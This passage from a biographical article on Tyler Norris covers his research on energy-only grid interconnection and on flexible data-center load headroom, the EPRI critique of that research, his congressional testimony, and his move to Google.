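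They then changed two assumptions. The utility had tested combinations of failures, but for ERIS they tested only single ones, following the utility's own proposal for temporary energy-only service. The utility had also assumed that plants near one another were all running unusually hard, whereas Norris and Watts used the cheapest mix of plants for meeting load. Upgrade costs fell as follows:

| Failures tested | Nearby plants running hard | Cheapest mix of plants |
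|---|---|---|
| Full set (NRIS) | $290 million | $139 million |
| Single failures only (ERIS) | $168 million | $82 million |

With both changes, the number of overloads fell from 36 to 9 and the cost fell by 72 percent, or $112 per kilowatt of solar capacity. The savings equal about 44 percent of the full $470 million cost, not counting any savings on the overloads that Norris and Watts could not reproduce. Changing the mix of plants saved more than reducing the number of failures. Norris and Watts noted that the utility had not documented how realistic its local cases were.

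The simulation did not estimate how much solar output the utility would have to curtail without the upgrades, so the savings can't be compared with the lost revenue. For a hypothetical 100-megawatt solar farm, saving $112 per kilowatt comes to $11.2 million. If the farm can sell 200,000 megawatt-hours a year at $40 each, curtailment at the 2022 Texas rate of 9 percent would lose it $720,000 a year, which would use up the savings in about 15.5 years, ignoring interest. At 3 percent curtailment, that would take about 47 years, longer than a solar farm is likely to last.

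Norris also gave FERC evidence that ERIS was not working well. In a preliminary analysis of more than 3,000 studies from five regions, average upgrade costs for solar were 40 percent lower under ERIS than under NRIS. The gap narrowed to 25 percent, and was no longer statistically significant, once he left out projects with little or no upgrade cost. In MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, ERIS projects had higher average costs. MISO had also recently lowered its threshold for charging them, from 20 percent to 10 percent. The operators in California and New York were closer to Texas's approach, since they assumed they could deal with overloaded lines by adjusting which plants ran.

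In the filing, Norris corrected a statement in his 2023 brief that operators curtail ERIS plants before NRIS plants in emergencies. He told FERC that operators of organized markets do not distinguish between the two when they run the grid. An ERIS plant in those markets does give up capacity payments and the upgrades that might have reduced its curtailment.

He recommended less restrictive ERIS studies, a way for ERIS projects to leave group studies early, and possibly a fixed entry fee in place of individual upgrade bills. He also warned that a large shift to ERIS could cause lasting bottlenecks where transmission planning was weak. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by reducing power plants' output, but voltage and stability problems are harder to manage and may need automatic controls, which can fail.

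### Energy-only service since the workshop

Two days after the workshop began, FERC invited further comments in its *Notice Requesting Post-Workshop Comment* (2024). FERC does not appear to have followed up with a general rule on ERIS studies. In July 2026, ACORE wrote that many of the reforms discussed at the workshop were still needed, including a more viable ERIS option.

Changes have come region by region. In August 2024, California's grid operator asked FERC to let it limit the number of projects that could compete for deliverability, while keeping an "unrestricted ability" to apply for energy-only service (CAISO 2024). FERC accepted the changes that September, according to Grid Strategies' *Interconnection Queue Rationing Reforms* (2025).

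In March 2026, FERC approved a plan by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, to combine interconnection with long-term transmission planning. Developers there will pay a standard charge per megawatt, with different rates for ERIS and NRIS. The charge resembles the entry fee Norris had raised, but SPP was already working on the plan in 2023, so it did not originate with his filing. SPP and MISO also let plants operate under ERIS while they wait for upgrades, and PJM was considering doing the same.

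In 2025, FERC also approved fast tracks for selected projects in PJM, MISO and SPP. These moved some plants ahead of others but didn't solve the problem of expensive upgrades. PJM chose 51 projects, and ten later dropped out, mainly because of high interconnection costs.

*Is Energy-Only Interconnection Working?*, a June 2026 paper by Norris, Patino-Echeverri and colleagues, evaluated ERIS using two decades of data, including about 4,500 cost studies. The share of ERIS projects with no upgrade costs fell from about 80 percent in the mid-2000s to 10 percent by 2022. Among projects that needed upgrades, ERIS was no cheaper than NRIS. The median ERIS project took 72 months from application to operation, compared with 74 months for the median NRIS project and 47 months in Texas. The ERIS share of new requests fell from 45 percent in 2000–2004 to 9 percent in 2020–2023.

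Norris and his co-authors blamed restrictive studies rather than the idea of energy-only service. They could not use their data to link upgrades to specific study assumptions, and a fuller grid would have made free connections rarer under any rules that charge for overloads. The cost data also left out California and New York, the two regions outside Texas where Norris had found the most flexible studies in 2024. The comparison therefore shows that the usual form of ERIS performs poorly, but it does not show how much cheaper a better form would be.

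*A Review of United States Energy-only Generator Interconnection Service Policy* (Gorman, Kahrl and colleagues, 2026), a companion review co-written by Norris, found that study rules differed widely between regions. One reason was that US regulators had preferred local flexibility to federal rules. By 2026, FERC and the regional grid operators were largely occupied with connecting data centers, according to ACORE.

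## The flexible-load study and the move to Google, 2024–2026

Norris told Duke Today that by early 2024 it was clear "something very different was happening". Large new customers, many of them data centers, were changing how utilities planned the power system. Working with Tim Profeta, a Duke public policy scholar, he took part in a meeting on the subject through the university's Nicholas Institute. *Rethinking Load Growth* came out of that meeting and became the most downloaded paper in the institute's history.

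Norris and colleagues collected forecasts that US winter peak load would rise from 694 gigawatts in 2024 to 843 in 2034, the fastest growth since the 1980s, and that data centers might account for up to 44 percent of the growth in electricity use through 2028. Some utilities were telling new customers to expect waits of seven to ten years, and transformers alone took two to five years to arrive.

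The forecasts were also uncertain. DeepSeek, an AI model that seemed to need less energy than its rivals, had just come out. When the Nicholas Institute released the study on February 11, it noted in *Three Key Takeaways* (2025) that regulators now had a reason not to overinvest. If customers could cut back at the peak, utilities could serve more load before committing to power plants that might prove unnecessary.

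### From generators to customers

Norris already knew that many of these delays came from the network upgrades that firm service often requires. He and his colleagues compared a flexible connection for customers with ERIS, the energy-only service for generators, and cited his 2023 brief and 2024 FERC filing on ERIS. He told Paces that the study was a "natural topic" because of his interest in energy-only connections and the Texas example.

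A few grid companies had begun to offer something similar. In 2022 ERCOT set up an interim process for large customers who wanted to connect within two years. It proposed to study customers as flexible loads if they could cut their demand when instructed. Pacific Gas and Electric had a smaller program in California. Norris told Paces that such options hardly existed elsewhere.

### How the study works

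Norris and colleagues used hourly demand data from 2016 through 2024 for 22 balancing authorities that together serve 95 percent of US peak load. For each one, they set a summer and a winter ceiling at the season's highest demand in those years, reasoning that planners had already prepared the system to serve that much. Spring and fall months used the ceiling of the nearer season.

They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it the system would have to cut to stay under the ceiling:

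cut in an hour = max(0, existing demand + new load − ceiling)

Suppose the ceiling is 100 gigawatts, existing demand is 96 and new customers want 10. The total would be 106, so the new customers have to cut 6 gigawatts and can still draw 4. They can draw all 10 if existing demand is 88, and none if it reaches 100.

Adding up the cuts gives a curtailment rate for the year:

curtailment rate = energy cut in the year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

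The researchers averaged this rate over the nine years and used a computer to find the new load at which the average matched a chosen limit, such as 0.25 percent. They called this load curtailment-enabled headroom. Norris told Duke Today he was "shocked that no one had done this analysis before". The analysis needs little more than public demand data, and he told Paces that only such a simple method could have covered 22 systems.

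### How much load, and for how many hours

The national totals were large even at low curtailment rates:

| Curtailment rate | New load | Equivalent hours at zero power | Hours with any cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The third and fourth columns differ because the limit applies to energy rather than time. A data center that shut down completely would use up its whole allowance in about 22 hours, which is 0.25 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year. But in most of the hours when demand gets too high, it exceeds the ceiling by less than the full new load. The cuts are therefore shallower, averaging roughly a quarter of the new load, and spread over about 85 hours. In 73 of those hours, the new customers keep at least half their power. For comparison, two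 California programs that pay customers to cut back allow up to 180 hours of interruptions a year.

Doubling the curtailment rate from 0.25 to 0.5 percent adds only 22 gigawatts. Each extra gigawatt pushes demand over the ceiling in more hours and requires larger cuts in the hours that were already over it.

At the 0.5 percent rate, PJM had the most headroom, with 18 gigawatts, followed by MISO with 15. Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas together had 4.1 gigawatts. Relative to their size, systems with sharp peaks had more headroom than systems with steady demand. The researchers measured how steady demand was by the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. California's grid operator had a load factor of 76 percent in its critical season and could add less load, relative to its peak, than Arizona's largest utility, where demand was more uneven.

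### What the estimate leaves out

Norris and colleagues called their work a first-order estimate and wrote that it did not show the country could do without new power plants or lines. They left out transmission. A region's demand can stay below its past peak while a new data center overloads nearby lines, because planners designed those lines for existing customers. This is a serious gap in a study about faster connections, because Norris and colleagues identified transmission upgrades as a frequent cause of the slowest and most expensive connections.

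They also did not account for how long power plants take to start or how quickly they can change output. A large data center that suddenly drops its load can disturb the voltage nearby. In regions with a lot of solar and wind, the grid may no longer be at greatest risk when demand is highest.

Some of their choices lowered the estimate. They did not count the reserve margin. Norris told Paces that including it would have raised the totals, though new customers could not use all of it without making shortages more likely. He thought the result would still be substantial "even if it's half of those figures".

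Growth in demand from electric heating, vehicles and factories would also use some of the headroom, which the study measured above the demand of past years.

### Would data centers agree to it?

James McWalter of Paces raised the practical objection on the podcast that data center developers expect "five nines" reliability, meaning that power is available 99.999 percent of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. A connection that allows 85 hours of cuts looks unacceptable by that standard.

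Norris answered that a data center can draw less from the grid without switching off servers. It can run on its own generators or batteries, or send work that can wait, such as training AI models, to another region. He added that the standard applies to the chips, while much of a data center's load is cooling and other equipment. In the Southeast, the risk of shortages is highest on freezing mornings, when cooling needs are low. Many data centers also draw well below their rated maximum, with estimates ranging from 50 to 85 percent.

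His reply shows that flexibility is technically possible, but he conceded that nobody had good data on how much work companies could move or how often. Pollution rules limit how long diesel backup generators can run. Answering users' requests, which cannot wait, uses about 60 percent of an AI model's yearly energy, while training uses 30 to 40 percent.

McWalter's experience suggests that reluctance was a bigger obstacle than technology. He had offered a major technology company a gigawatt from a utility that was short of power on only five days a year. The company was not interested, and the area was not among its top 15 locations.

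Norris partly blamed a habit of treating firm service as the only kind lenders would finance, and he hoped that a few successful flexible contracts would change that habit. He also told Paces that Duke Energy had just said it would require data centers above 100 megawatts to take part in demand response programs, in which customers cut their load on request. The details of the requirement were still unclear.

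### The EPRI critique

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, by Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, made the most detailed challenge in November 2026. Two of the three work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization with many utility members. The study used a model that finds the cheapest hourly operation of power plants, storage and lines between 16 US regions. The researchers kept power plants at 2024 levels, added up to 150 gigawatts of new load and had the model place it where it would need the fewest cuts in power use.

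Their yearly totals were close to those of Norris and colleagues. They found that with 100 gigawatts of new load, customers would lose about 0.5 percent of their energy over 146 hours, compared with 98 gigawatts and 177 hours in the Duke study. But they disagreed with Norris and colleagues about what those totals mean for a data center. With only 50 gigawatts added, 14 of the 16 regions had at least one hour in which new customers had to cut more than 90 percent of their load.

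Johnson and colleagues wrote that earlier estimates reported only the energy lost per year. That is unfair to the Duke study, which also gave the number of hours, the length of the cuts and the share of load that remained. But Norris and colleagues did not highlight the hour with the largest cut, and their formula leads to the same conclusion, that the whole new load must be cut when existing demand reaches the ceiling.

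The hour with the deepest cut determines what equipment a data center needs. One AI data center has demonstrated a 25 percent cut for three hours, which would cover many of the shallow events but not the worst one. To keep running through that hour, a data center needs backup for almost its entire load. If it has to buy new generators, it faces the same equipment queue that is delaying utilities, and it pays for the equipment instead of the utility.

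The other problem was where the data centers would be built. EPRI expected 49 gigawatts of new data center load by 2030, about 13 of them in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. The model would have put less than 4 gigawatts there. Without new power plants, data centers in that region would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year.

Johnson and colleagues treated their results as upper bounds, mainly because their model also left out lines within regions. However, they assumed that no region had spare capacity in 2024, which lowers the estimate wherever a region did have some.

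They found that relying on existing plants instead of building new ones raised wholesale energy prices by 4 percent at 75 gigawatts and 28 percent at 150. The power system as a whole still cost less to run and expand, not counting what data centers would spend on backup or lose by doing less work.

A follow-up study from Duke found more favorable results over a longer period. According to the Nicholas Institute (2026), it added the economics of planning and running power plants over the next five to ten years. In the study, Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing found that data centers could cut construction of new gas plants by up to 15 percent if they disconnected during the costliest 1 or 2 percent of peak hours, according to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*. Ross said emissions might rise at first, as existing coal and gas plants ran more, but expected them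 to fall later as utilities built more renewables.

### Congress and the press

Norris testified in a personal capacity before the House Energy and Commerce Committee's energy subcommittee on March 5, 2025. JD Supra's *Scaling for Growth* lists him as the minority's witness, alongside executives from PJM, Southern Company and a rural electric cooperative.

In *Congressional Testimony of Tyler H. Norris of Duke University* (2025), Norris compared the 98 gigawatts of headroom with Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, which he estimated at 15 to 25 gigawatts. He wrote that the grid could accommodate up to four or five projects of that size if they accepted curtailment at the 0.5 percent rate. Developers would have to spread the projects widely, since even PJM had only 18 gigawatts of headroom.

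He devoted much of the testimony to generators, repeating his call for less restrictive ERIS studies and asking for rules that would let new plants use grid capacity that existing plants had reserved but did not fully need. He wrote that charging developers for large grid upgrades was like making truck fleets pay for the interstate highways before construction began.

Norris also presented flexibility as a way to allow time for slower projects, such as transmission lines and nuclear plants. He warned that rushing to build too many gas plants could discourage investment in those alternatives. According to Axios' *AI power demand sets off Hill alarm bells* (2025), he told the panel that "there will not be a nuclear renaissance in the United States" if Congress repeals the tax credit for nuclear power or weakens the Energy Department's loan office.

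Norris later told Duke Today that the House had passed an appropriations bill calling on the Energy Department to study flexible loads with FERC, the national laboratories and universities. He took the vote as a sign of bipartisan support. The Senate would also have to agree before the department was obliged to act.

*Time* magazine put Norris on its 2025 TIME100 Climate list. He then made the argument in a *New York Times* essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted on November 5 as *A simple fix to America’s soaring electricity prices* (2025). He opened with households whose bills had jumped, though he attributed most of the recent increases to gas prices and spending on the grid. He suggested that data centers unable to cut their own load could pay homes and businesses to use less electricity at peak hours.

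The essay simplified the study in two ways. Norris wrote that large users would need to curb demand "0.25 percent of the time", or about 22 hours a year, but that figure assumes they shut down completely. In the study, they would cut at least some of their demand during about 85 hours a year. He also wrote that the country could then add data centers "without burdening household electricity users", although he and his co-authors had not modeled prices or bills.

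He also pointed to a federal policy change on October 23, when the Energy Department directed FERC to propose a rule that would let large customers connect years sooner if they agreed to cut back when power was short.

### The Google job

Norris joined Google in November 2025. The reprint of his essay that month identified him only as a Duke fellow. In the essay, he cited Google's flexible contracts in Indiana, Tennessee and Arkansas as examples. Earlier that year, he had told North Carolina regulators that Google's agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority were the "first documented case" of their kind, according to Canary Media's *NC debates data centers and clean energy vs. utilities' preferred natural gas*.

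Norris is Head of Market Innovation on Google's Advanced Energy team, according to DISTRIBUTECH's conference profile *Tyler Norris*, which describes his work as modernizing power markets in response to demand from AI. He started the job while finishing his doctorate. The profile still lists him as a Duke fellow doing doctoral research, but Latitude Media called him a "then-PhD student" in early 2026, so it is unclear whether he has completed the degree. His research on generators continued to appear after the move, including the two 2026 papers on energy-only service.

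Google has since expanded its flexible contracts. Latief (2026) reported in *Tech giants collaborate on data centre energy efficiency* that the company announced a gigawatt of demand response in March 2026. Google states in *Powering our data centers* that it has written more than 1 gigawatt of demand response into long-term contracts with several US utilities and meets such commitments by shifting computing work to other times and places. Its agreements in Indiana and Tennessee predate Norris's arrival.

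In September 2026, Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the software company Emerald AI helped launch the AI Energy Management Alliance, which promotes faster connections for flexible data centers. The alliance says the existing US grid could accommodate roughly 100 gigawatts of data centers if they operate flexibly, close to Norris's figure for a 0.5 percent curtailment rate. Johnson and colleagues estimate the practical total at about half that, and lower if companies build where they currently plan to.
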